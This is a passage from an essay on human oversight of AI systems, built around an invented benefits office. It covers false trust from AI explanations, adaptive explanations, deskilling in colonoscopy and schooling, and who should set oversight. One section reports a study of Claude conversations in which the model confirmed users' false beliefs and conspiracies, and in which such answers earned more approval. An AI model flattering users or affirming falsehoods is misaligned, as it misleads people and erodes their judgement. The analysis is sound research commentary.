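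An experiment with a less common form of explanation looks more encouraging at first. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged a language model's answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned more for judging correctly.

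| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than their figures support. They conclude that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that full reasoning persuaded people whether or not the answer was right. But people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than those who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones. In the last column, they did as well as the group that saw both sides. People who saw the summary also judged both right and wrong answers slightly better. Each percentage is based on only about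 100 judgements and could easily be off by ten points, so even the drop from 54 to 47 per cent may be due to chance. Showing both sides is a good idea, but it needs a much larger test.

In 83 per cent of cases, participants said that one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written those arguments afterwards. The full reasoning that the AI had produced on the way to its answer scored only 56.5 per cent. People accepted 87 per cent of the answers when they found that reasoning helpful and 36 per cent when they didn't, but they judged only 56 per cent correctly when they found it helpful, compared with 67 per cent when they didn't. Feeling that one has understood an explanation therefore seems to be a poor sign that the answer is right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that people's trust in step-by-step explanations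 depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, and that those with more trust found fewer errors in the steps.

Sources may work better than explanations because people can check them. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), which summarises that study, presents a tool that splits an answer about scientific papers into separate claims and shows which of them the papers support. In an experiment, 26 researchers edited a model's text, once with this tool and once with ordinary source citations.

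The researchers trusted the model less when they used the tool, but they changed its text no more than they did with citations. They appreciated the detail but found the screen cluttered, and they were short of time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people can become more sceptical without acting on it. Their measure, the number of characters the researchers changed, is crude, because correcting a crucial "not" takes only a few keystrokes. But it is quite believable that a caseworker with two minutes per file would also doubt the software more and confirm its refusals anyway.

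These experiments used models that companies have since replaced. Newer models are right more often, so following them is wiser on average, but they may also write more persuasive reasons when they are wrong.

### Three remedies compared

A short summary with more detail on request saves time. If the benefits software's full explanation takes a minute to read, a caseworker with 200 files a day would spend three hours and twenty minutes reading every explanation, or 20 minutes if he opened one in ten. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's inner workings until somebody asks for them, though they didn't test this. The nearest test is the button in the meal experiment, which did about as well as the other two ways of making people think. Brevity alone doesn't seem to help, since brief reasoning raised agreement about as much as long reasoning in the hiring experiment.

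The office would also have to choose carefully what goes into the summary. If the first screen shows "undeclared earnings" and the words "loan repayment" are one click away, the caseworker has no reason to click. The summary should show the deposit with its date, sender and any accompanying message.

The caseworker could instead judge the claim himself before seeing the recommendation. In one of their apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate every price before they saw the formula. People who could see the formula then corrected its large mistakes just as well as people who couldn't. In the hiring experiment, the AI's reasoning still swayed people who had decided first. But everyone in that experiment decided first, so we can't tell from it whether deciding first helped.

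At five minutes a file, judging all 200 files first would take almost 17 hours a day. If a tenth of the recommendations are refusals, as in the invented test of past claims, judging only those 20 first would take 100 minutes. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they trusted and liked least. In those cases, the forcing versions helped people choose both the right ingredient to replace and its best replacement, but this benefit was clear only among those who enjoy mental effort. People who enjoy mental effort and those who don't benefited about equally when it came to finding the ingredient alone.

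Explanations that make checking easy look the most promising for the office, because they let a careful person check more in the two minutes he has. A link from "undeclared earnings" to the line in the bank statement takes seconds to follow, while a paragraph about typical patterns of hidden income gives him nothing to check. The software could also point out what is unusual about a file. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warned participants about apartments with strange layouts in their last experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Explaining why a model is uncertain might direct people's attention in a similar way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations of a model's uncertainty with explanations of its verdict in a fact-checking task.

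A caseworker can check only what somebody has recorded. If the brother's transfer came without a message, the caseworker could find that the deposit matched the statement and refuse the claim with more confidence than before. In such cases the screen should show what is missing, for example "The reason for this payment is unknown", and give the claimant's phone number. The hiring experiment suggests that telling people about a gap isn't always enough when they also read a persuasive argument, so it would be sensible to leave the argument out at first, then use the test files to see whether adding it helps or hurts.

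### Adjusting detail to a person's inferred capacity

Margondai and Mouloua recommend that the system adjust its explanations to each user's mental state. In their model, the best policy is to give information while users feel in control and have received little, then withhold it when their sense of control is low. They suggest tracking this sense of control through repeated questions or signals such as heart rate, and giving less information to people with less working memory. Margondai and colleagues also propose adapting explanations to personality, giving full reasons to people high in openness and short summaries to extraverts.

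The argument for shorter explanations has some merit. A twelve-page letter doesn't help a claimant act if she can't get through it, however complete it is. Doctors and teachers adjust their explanations all the time, and the Court of Justice of the European Union requires explanations to be concise and intelligible. If a shorter letter lets more people find the mistake in their case, it makes them more able to act.

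Margondai and Mouloua's policy balances decision quality against the feeling of control, but it doesn't aim to preserve the practical ability to object, which people can lose while still feeling in control. Suppose the benefits software infers that the claimant is easily overwhelmed and sends her a letter saying only that her income was too high, while another claimant gets a letter naming the deposit. The first woman may find her letter clear and feel calm, but she can't tell that the office mistook a loan for earnings. She has been disempowered because she has lost the practical ability to object, even though she never knew she had it.

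The system will also misjudge many people. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claimants would be overwhelmed by the full letter, and the software classifies 80 per cent of people correctly in both groups. It would give the short letter to 160 people who needed it and to 160 who didn't. Someone may read slowly because they are reading in a second language, using a phone with a cracked screen or taking particular care. Personality is an even weaker basis for choosing the letter, because the subgroup results behind that proposal are so uncertain.

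Margondai and Mouloua ask whether it would be fair to give people with lower capacity less information relevant to their decisions, and warn that systems that infer mental states could enable manipulation or surveillance. They also suggest that people may need to be told how the system adjusts its explanations. That would help, but a notice saying "We have shortened this letter for you" is useful only if the recipient can get the full letter.

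People can also set the amount of detail themselves. In *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, a summary of work with Jonathan Dodge, Adenuga (2024) proposes letting users customise explanations and go through them at their own pace. Adenuga warns that adding controls can eventually make people feel less in control, so a single "show me more" button is probably better than ten sliders. Adenuga also suggests that controls with no real effect may be useful in low-stakes settings such as training, because they can satisfy people as much as real ones do. Using such a control in a benefits letter, however, would deceive the recipient.

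Adaptation therefore seems acceptable when it changes the order, wording or length of an explanation but leaves everyone the facts they need to act. For the claimant, these are the deposit, how the office classified it and how to appeal. The office could test its short letter on people who find official letters difficult, giving some of them the short version and others the full one. The letters would describe cases with a known mistake, and the office would count how many people in each group found the mistake and wrote an objection that an appeals officer could use. If the short letter did better, the office would have good grounds for sending it first and the full version on request.

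The policy would be even worse for overseers. After 150 files, the caseworker is tired and feels little control, so the software would stop explaining its recommendations just when he was most likely to miss an error. It would reduce scrutiny of its own work based on a guess about his state of mind. If the office can tell that he is exhausted, it should give him a break or pass the remaining files to a colleague.

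## Whether relying on AI weakens judgement and skill

A break can restore a tired caseworker's attention, but not knowledge he has lost. Suppose he assessed claims by hand for ten years, then spent three years confirming the software's recommendations. He can still override the software, and he gets a clear explanation of every refusal. But he may have forgotten which deposits tend to be loans, or he may doubt himself whenever he disagrees with the software. A colleague who started last year may never have learned to assess a claim.

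People who rely on AI may not notice a change in their own judgement or skill, so researchers have to compare how well people work without AI before and after they have used it.

### Autonomy within a field of skill

A person can lose autonomy in one part of her life and keep it elsewhere. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, define domain-specific autonomy as the capacity for self-governed action in a particular field of skill or expertise. It requires both competence, meaning the ability to make informed judgements in that field, and authentic values, meaning that the person's aims and preferences in her work are really her own.

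Decision aids can reduce competence immediately, because most give no sign when they are likely to fail. A radiologist can see that a patient isn't holding his breath during an MRI scan, and she knows that this will spoil the image. The benefits software gives the caseworker no such sign when it mistakes a loan for earnings. His work goes smoothly and feels as if it is going well, so he can't tell when to follow the software and when to stop and think. Buijsman and colleagues describe this as a problem of metacognition, people's ability to monitor and steer their own thinking.

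Competence can also decline over months or years. In one cited study, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to work unaided. In another, auditors who had mostly used audit software were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. People can lose confidence as well as knowledge. A caseworker who still recognises a loan but no longer dares to overrule the software will follow its recommendation to refuse the claim.

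Changes in values are harder to observe. After thousands of recommendations that treat unexplained deposits as earnings, the caseworker might come to see most claimants as cheats. Buijsman and colleagues hold that such a change can be authentic only if he can become aware of it, since otherwise he can't judge whether it fits the person he wants to be. They cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant biased for or against it. The writers tended to adopt the assistant's view, even when asked for their opinion afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30 per cent when it didn't. The experiment covered a single writing task, so it doesn't show that such shifts lead to different values over years.

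### Colonoscopies with the software switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. A standard measure of the doctor's work is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, which was then on or off depending on the date.

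The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The true fall is probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to AI help become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the fall may be due more to reduced attention than to lost skill.

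This was an observational study, so other changes that winter could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are much more common after 60. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age group and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, still considers differences between the patients a major concern. She also points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Busier centres might have shortened inspections, which could explain the fall without any loss of skill.

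The examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also lower than the 28.4 per cent before the software arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. An earlier randomised trial had found that the same software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have brought the rate here to about 34 per cent. The doctors' skills may have declined so much that the software only partly made up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study's data aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

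A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured skill by counting the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

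| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first period and the last. But the figures for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

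Both results may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary. This would make sense if doctors had formed a habit of waiting for the software to mark something, because the habit would do harm on days when the software was off but fade once the software had gone for good. Alternatively, the Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software much, as they were experienced and found no more growths with it than without it.

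In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a "signal" from a single study open to confounding, not as a demonstrated effect. The review's nine main studies don't include the Norwegian trial, which would have strengthened the case for caution. Budzyń and colleagues later called their own work hypothesis-generating. The Polish result doesn't show that AI makes doctors worse, but it gives hospitals good reason to measure how doctors perform without AI.

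### Students with and without a guarded tutor

A person can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place, and the evidence for that is better. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a field experiment with about 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. One group could use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. Another used a tutor built on the same model with input from teachers. This tutor gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. A control group had only textbooks and notes.

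During practice, students with the ordinary chat scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, and those with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, the chat group scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, while the tutor group did about as well as the control group, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. For example, if the control group had averaged 40 points in practice and 60 in the exam, the chat group would have averaged about 59 and 50, and the tutor group about 91 and 60.

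The guarded tutor prevented the harm, but students who used it learned no more than students with a textbook, even though it more than doubled their practice scores. A teacher who looked only at those scores would have overestimated how much the students had learned, and a manager who judged new caseworkers by their results with the software could make the same mistake. Newer models than GPT-4 would give more correct answers, which could make copying them even more tempting.

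### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Relying on AI could also affect judgement outside work, for example when people ask it whether to leave a partner. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. For instance, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time might let an AI write her comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't express her view, she is disempowered in this sense, even though she could have written her own.

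Conversations rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. Claude models rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe. Where it was moderate or severe, they also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief.

| Pattern | What happens | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
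|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms or encourages false beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | Less common, but over 0.01% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | Less common, but over 0.01% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but if people had 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000 a day. The rates also varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the distortions, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Most users who came to believe in conspiracies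 that Claude had confirmed kept believing in them.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only for conversations with signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret. Training a model mainly to please users in the moment could therefore make the problem worse. In an artificial test, Sharma and colleagues found that one of Anthropic's own preference models, which score possible answers during training, neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

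The true rates could be higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say its advice was bad. But the study doesn't compare them with life without AI, where people also ask friends whether a partner is "toxic" and get confident answers. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 per cent came within one level of a human's rating, but a one-level error can still confuse moderate with severe. The study also analysed each conversation alone, so it can't show whether anyone's judgement got worse over time. It does show people handing over judgements they might want to make themselves, which is a reason to follow some of them for longer.

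### The case for delegating

People who tried to do everything themselves would have little time for what they care about. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) observe in *Safeguarding Autonomy* that full autonomy would require control over every part of one's life, which is impossible in practice. They think people should instead be able to decide when and in what form they give up autonomy. For example, a research leader who hands her correspondence to an AI agent loses some practice at declining requests politely but gains two mornings a week for writing. If she values that time more than the practice, delegating gives her more control over her life.

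Losing some skills matters little. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Buijsman and colleagues say much the same of programmers who write less code by hand, provided that they produce better programs with AI than without it. Supporters of delegation can also point to results that matter more than unaided skill. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent.

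A real loss of skill can still be worth accepting. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before they get AI. Afterwards they find them in 34 per cent with the AI on, but only 22 per cent with it off. Patients as a group still benefit as long as the AI is on for more than half of the examinations. With the actual Polish figures they would never benefit, because the doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had before it arrived. The argument for delegation therefore depends on measuring detection rates both with the AI on and with it off.

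In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe what may have happened as skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to other parts, such as making sure they see the whole bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is unavailable or wrong. But people can reallocate their attention only if they get to use the time they save. If the benefits office fills that time by giving the caseworker more files, he loses a skill without gaining anything he values.

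### When a loss matters

These arguments suggest that losing a skill matters if the person must still supervise the task, would on reflection object to the loss, or cannot take the task back.

| Skill | Must she still supervise? | Would she object? | Can she take the task back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long division, after years with a calculator | Hardly, since calculators are very reliable | Probably not | Yes, slowly |
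| Finding adenomas | Yes | Very likely | Perhaps quickly, if the Norwegian result holds |
| Assessing housing claims | Yes | Some caseworkers would | Not if the experienced assessors have left |
| Finding the right words for a partner | Yes, since the message goes out in her name | Some of Claude's users did | Usually |

The criterion sorts these cases sensibly, but each part of it needs a qualification. A supervisor needs only the skills that supervision requires, so the caseworker can forget how to add up a bank statement as long as he can recognise a doubtful deposit. Someone who keeps a skill may also still supervise badly. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. An office in that position might do better to stop asking people to supervise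 each decision than to pay to keep them in practice.

Reflection is unreliable if the software has changed the values a person reflects with. The users who went on believing in conspiracies would presumably have said they had no objection. It would help to ask people before they start what they would not want to lose, then show them later how their decisions have changed. The caseworker could look at twenty claims he decided three years ago and see whether he would now refuse more of them. The claimant's objections should count too, because she is the one who suffers if he no longer minds refusing people.

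The last condition is too broad. Most people couldn't go back to growing their own food, and few worry about it. Being unable to return to a task matters mainly when the replacement may fail, when failure would do serious harm, or when a single supplier could exploit the dependence. "Loss" is also too narrow, since it leaves out the students who never learned the mathematics. The criterion should also cover skills people would otherwise have developed.

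With these changes, the part about supervision is the most useful in practice. A manager can check the job description to see whether an employee must catch the software's mistakes, then test whether the employee can. The other two parts require judgements about what a person would want or might need, and reasonable people will often disagree about those.

### Protecting the skills that people still need

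Buijsman and colleagues recommend designing how people and software work together, as well as the model. The software could warn users when a case is unlike those it was trained on, or point out facts it doesn't take into account. The researchers describe NarxCare, which uses patients' medicine purchases, including painkillers for their pets, to predict whether they are addicted to opioids. A note that a vet had prescribed the drug would give the doctor reason to doubt the score. For the claimant, the equivalent would be a note that she had sent her brother 900 euros a few months earlier.

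Buijsman and colleagues also prefer to give people and AI separate tasks, because someone who only corrects software gets little practice. In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system each read the images independently, and either could send a woman for further tests. The radiologist kept doing the whole job, and the two together detected more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists. To protect people's values, Buijsman and colleagues suggest small obstacles that make users stop and reflect, and systems that adapt to each user's values. They accept that many of these ideas are untested.

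Van de Sande and colleagues are among those who recommend regular practice without AI when people and software must share a task. If the caseworker spent one day a month assessing claims by hand at fifteen minutes each, he would finish about 27 that day instead of 200, and his monthly output would fall by roughly 4 per cent. But this practice may not be enough. In the Polish study, almost half of the examinations after the software arrived were done without it, and detection in those examinations still fell. If the fall was real, working unaided didn't prevent it. The caseworker would probably also need feedback, for example from old claims with known answers, and the office should record his results with and without the software separately.

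Other precautions have to come before anyone uses the system. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues go through the stages of building a machine-learning system and attach a question to each effect on users' autonomy that they find. Their four general concerns would lead the benefits office to ask questions like these:

- Competence that never develops: Will someone who starts work with this software ever learn to assess a claim without it?
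- Over-reliance: Could a caseworker ignore the recommendations and still meet his targets, or does his workload force him to depend on them?
- Software that decides in the user's place: Does the screen offer choices besides paying and refusing, such as phoning the claimant?
- A mismatch between data and reality: Do the past decisions in the training data show who was entitled to benefit, or only whom the office refused?

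The question about learning is the most urgent, because once the experienced assessors have retired, the office will have nobody left to teach the new ones.

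## Who should set the level of oversight

A benefits office doesn't have to ask such questions before it buys software, and the answers may be unwelcome. Somebody still has to decide how closely people watch a system, what they can change and how much they learn about it. Lawmakers, providers, deployers, users and affected people all have some claim to make that choice, but how strong each claim is depends on the system. A novelist might let an AI assistant rewrite a chapter without asking her, a hospital might let software clear head scans that show no bleeding, and the benefits office might let its software send out refusals.

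### Lawmakers, providers and deployers

Lawmakers can protect people who have no say in how an AI system is bought or designed. When a benefits office and its supplier agree on a system's price and interface, the claimant isn't consulted. A law can give her a right to appeal regardless of what the office and supplier prefer. It can also stop a hospital from undercutting its competitors by dropping a safety check.

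But lawmakers know little about each setting. A rule that a person must review every recommendation could increase errors, even though it sounds protective. In the invented test of past claims, reviewing only the refusals reduced the number of errors, while reviewing the payments as well increased it. A parliament could hardly know which result to expect in a particular office, and the next version of the software might change it. Regulators can look more closely, but they can't visit every office.

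Providers know the system best. The company behind the hospital's software knows which scans it used to train the model and hears about faults from many hospitals. But it also profits when people use the product, and checking makes the software slower and more expensive to use, so the company has a reason to recommend less of it. A provider can have this conflict of interest without acting in bad faith. König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services*, gives the example of social media filters. A filter that simply maximises attention may favour negative posts because they hold people's attention, even if nobody designed it to do so.

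Deployers know things that suppliers don't, for example that one junior doctor reads all the scans between midnight and six. The hospital's radiologists also have professional duties to patients. But a radiologist's time costs money every day, while a missed bleed may never appear in the hospital's accounts, so managers may save on staff. Professionals also have their own interests, and might defend a check that no longer catches anything to protect their jobs.

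### What users control when they change the settings

Of all users, the novelist has the best claim to set the level of oversight, because the book is hers. If the assistant flattens her prose, she suffers most, and no official knows better than she does how her sentences should sound. Even if she slowly forgets how to edit without help, that is normally her own risk to take. But she may lack information she needs to choose well, such as how often the assistant changes her meaning or whether the provider designed it to keep her subscribed.

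Providers often respond by offering more settings. König argues that letting people configure an opaque service is a less straightforward solution than it appears, because they first have to translate their values into something the software can weigh. He cites assistants that detect meeting requests in emails, which can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes.

Suppose the novelist's assistant checks 200 sentences, 40 of which she would want to change. One setting misses 4 of those and flags 16 good sentences. Another misses 16 and flags 4 good ones. Both are right about 180 sentences, or 90 per cent, so she can't choose between them on accuracy. She has to work out whether a missed dull sentence bothers her more than a needless interruption, and she will probably have to try both settings to find out. If she keeps the default, she accepts a trade-off that somebody else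 chose.

She also makes these choices inside a service that somebody else owns. König compares configuring it to a psychometric test that users give themselves. They learn to describe themselves in the software's terms while the system collects information about them. The provider knows far more about the novelist than she knows about the provider. She can't see what else the assistant is optimising, and she can adjust only what the provider built controls for. Even controls with no effect can please users, so her satisfaction would be poor evidence that she was in control.

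König accepts that adjusting a system can help people arrive at more considered preferences, although it can also help someone with extreme views build a more one-sided news feed. His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure how often either happens. Some of it also applies less well now than it did in 2022. The novelist can now tell a language model to leave her long sentences alone, which is much easier than working out her preferences as numbers on a set of sliders. But she may reveal even more about herself this way, and she still has to check whether the model followed her instruction. She can do that by comparing the edited chapter with her draft. Someone with a filtered news feed can't make that comparison, because she never sees the posts that the filter left out.

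### Power that nobody can check

A user who is happy with her settings may still depend on a company that can change them at any time. In the doctoral thesis *Freedom in the Digital Age* (TU Delft), Maas (2025) argues that being subject to such power is itself a loss of freedom if nobody can check it.

On a common liberal view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Taken to its extreme, this view would count a slave as free if his master never gave him an order. Maas prefers the republican view (unrelated to the American party), which the philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived. On this view, the slave of a kind master is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time and nothing would stop him. Republicans call such unchecked power domination. It does harm even while the master behaves well, because a person who depends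 on someone else's mood can't make reliable plans.

Maas applies the idea to a bank that uses software to judge loan applications. The applicant needs approval and can't grant it to herself. The bank can, by using software that its developers shaped, so the bank and the developers both have power over her. Maas traces the domination in such cases to three sources:

- Decision-making power: Developers and deployers choose a system's goals and acceptable error rates, and decide whether it should exist at all. Other people have to live with the results.
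- Technical opacity: If nobody can tell why a system produced a result, or whose choice led to it, the applicant may have no one to hold to account.
- Social structures: Laws, markets and economic inequality strengthen the companies and make it harder for others to challenge them. Large technology companies, for example, lobby over the rules that are meant to restrain them.

Better explanations would therefore solve only part of the problem. Voluntary consultation wouldn't solve it either, because people would still depend on the developer's goodwill to be invited and heard. Maas wants them to have a secure place in the design process and suggests exploring other forms of ownership for AI.

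Maas answers the objection that everybody depends on other people, including doctors and bus drivers, by arguing that dependence is compatible with freedom if the person can influence and contest the decisions, even if she rarely needs to. This is a good reply, but it means the size of the problem depends on what checks already exist. The claimant can appeal and can demand information under the GDPR, so the power over her is not completely unchecked.

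The degree of domination also depends partly on how much a person relies on the powerful party. The novelist can switch to another assistant, whereas the claimant has only one benefits office. Maas puts particular weight on public services and healthcare because people can't function in society without them. In the claimant's case, however, the office seems to be a greater threat to her freedom than the developer, because the office can stop using the software or ignore it.

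### Building oversight on distrust

If unchecked power is the problem, finding a kinder decision-maker won't solve it. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka observed that democracies can produce trust by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens can more safely trust a government that has to face elections and obey the courts. The same reasoning applies to people who oversee AI, since they may lack competence or have bad incentives. It suggests six principles, which the benefits office could apply like this:

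- Justification: The office publishes its reasons for using the software, with test results showing how many errors its caseworkers catch.
- Periodical mandates: An outside auditor serves for three years and then has to leave, so it gains little by pleasing the office.
- Collective decisions: A panel of three, and not a single manager, decides whether the software may send refusals.
- Limited powers: The auditor can order the office to reopen cases but can't write the rules on benefits.
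- Accountability: Claimants can appeal, and can go to court if the appeal fails.
- Transparency: The office publishes how its oversight works and what it has found, in language that claimants can follow.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after three years takes their knowledge of the software with them. The principles also work better against bad incentives than against a lack of competence, since three panel members who all trust the software may be no better than one. A written justification can create a false sense of certainty. The office can count the loans its caseworkers missed, but people disagree about how to measure fairness.

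Distrust is still a sensible starting point, because nobody has to know in advance which of the five candidates will behave well. But it mostly determines who checks whom, so an office with excellent auditors could still treat every unexplained deposit as earnings if nobody who lives on benefits had a say in the rule.

### Asking the people a system affects

Affected people bear the consequences, and they know things that officials may not, such as how often brothers lend each other money. Officials might think they can imagine a claimant's point of view well enough. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested that assumption with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain.

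In the first of three studies, a representative American sample chose between a public servant and an AI program that decided faster but wrongly rejected more benefit claims. On a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), claimants averaged 5.9 points lower than other people. When non-claimants guessed how claimants would answer, they guessed 6.4 points too high. In a British study, non-claimants could earn money for accurate guesses but still guessed 4.2 points too high. Claimants guessed non-claimants' answers almost correctly. Non-claimants who knew a claimant, or had once claimed other benefits themselves, were not detectably more accurate.

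These differences are small, and the choices were hypothetical. But claimants made up only about a fifth of the American sample, so a government that followed average opinion would mostly be following people with nothing at stake. It might also misjudge what claimants want. In the third study, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, even though claimants are the ones waiting for the money. In the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), Dong calls it a "dangerous assumption" that average opinion reflects everyone's situation.

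Developers who consult people about a system's design seldom give them much power over it. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) analysed 80 papers that described their approach as "participatory AI". Most of the projects asked people about particular details but did not let them make the main design decisions.

For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The researchers asked staff, donors, volunteer drivers and people from the receiving organisations to help design an algorithm that would recommend recipients.

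Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organisations and chose which of the two should get a donation. From these choices, a program learned how much weight the person gave to factors such as travel time and poverty. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and later chose whichever of their two models represented them better. The project produced 23 models, which rank the possible recipients of each new donation. These rankings count as votes from the people who made the models.

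The votes follow the Borda rule, which with three options gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. On average, participants wanted the charity's staff to have 46 per cent of the votes, the receiving organisations 24 per cent, the volunteers 19 per cent and the donors 11 per cent. Suppose the models within each group agree. The staff rank three organisations A, B, C, the volunteers rank them B, A, C, and the other two groups rank them C, B, A. With 100 votes in total, the scores are:

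- A: 2 × 46 + 19 = 111
- B: 46 + 2 × 19 + 24 + 11 = 119
- C: 2 × (24 + 11) = 70

B wins, although the largest group preferred A.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation using 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. The index was 68 for the dispatchers' choices and 42 for the algorithm's. The algorithm also sent more food to poorer areas, and its median trip was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles rather than 6.15. In actual use, a dispatcher would make the final choice and might not follow the algorithm's recommendations.

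The people who eat the food took no part. The researchers explain that these people usually don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the receiving organisations represented their interests. The survey of claimants gives some reason to doubt such substitutes. The participants were all volunteers and nearly all white, and those who reported their household income averaged $65,700. They gave the most votes to the charity's staff, who knew the whole operation best. That was reasonable, but it left the receiving organisations, which are closest to hungry people, with about a quarter of the votes.

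Amsterdam consulted people much closer to the claimant's position. The city was developing Smart Check, a program to select welfare applications for investigation. In late 2021 it presented the program to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, according to the project overview on openresearch.amsterdam. The council objected to variables such as year of birth, and the developers removed those that might discriminate. But in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

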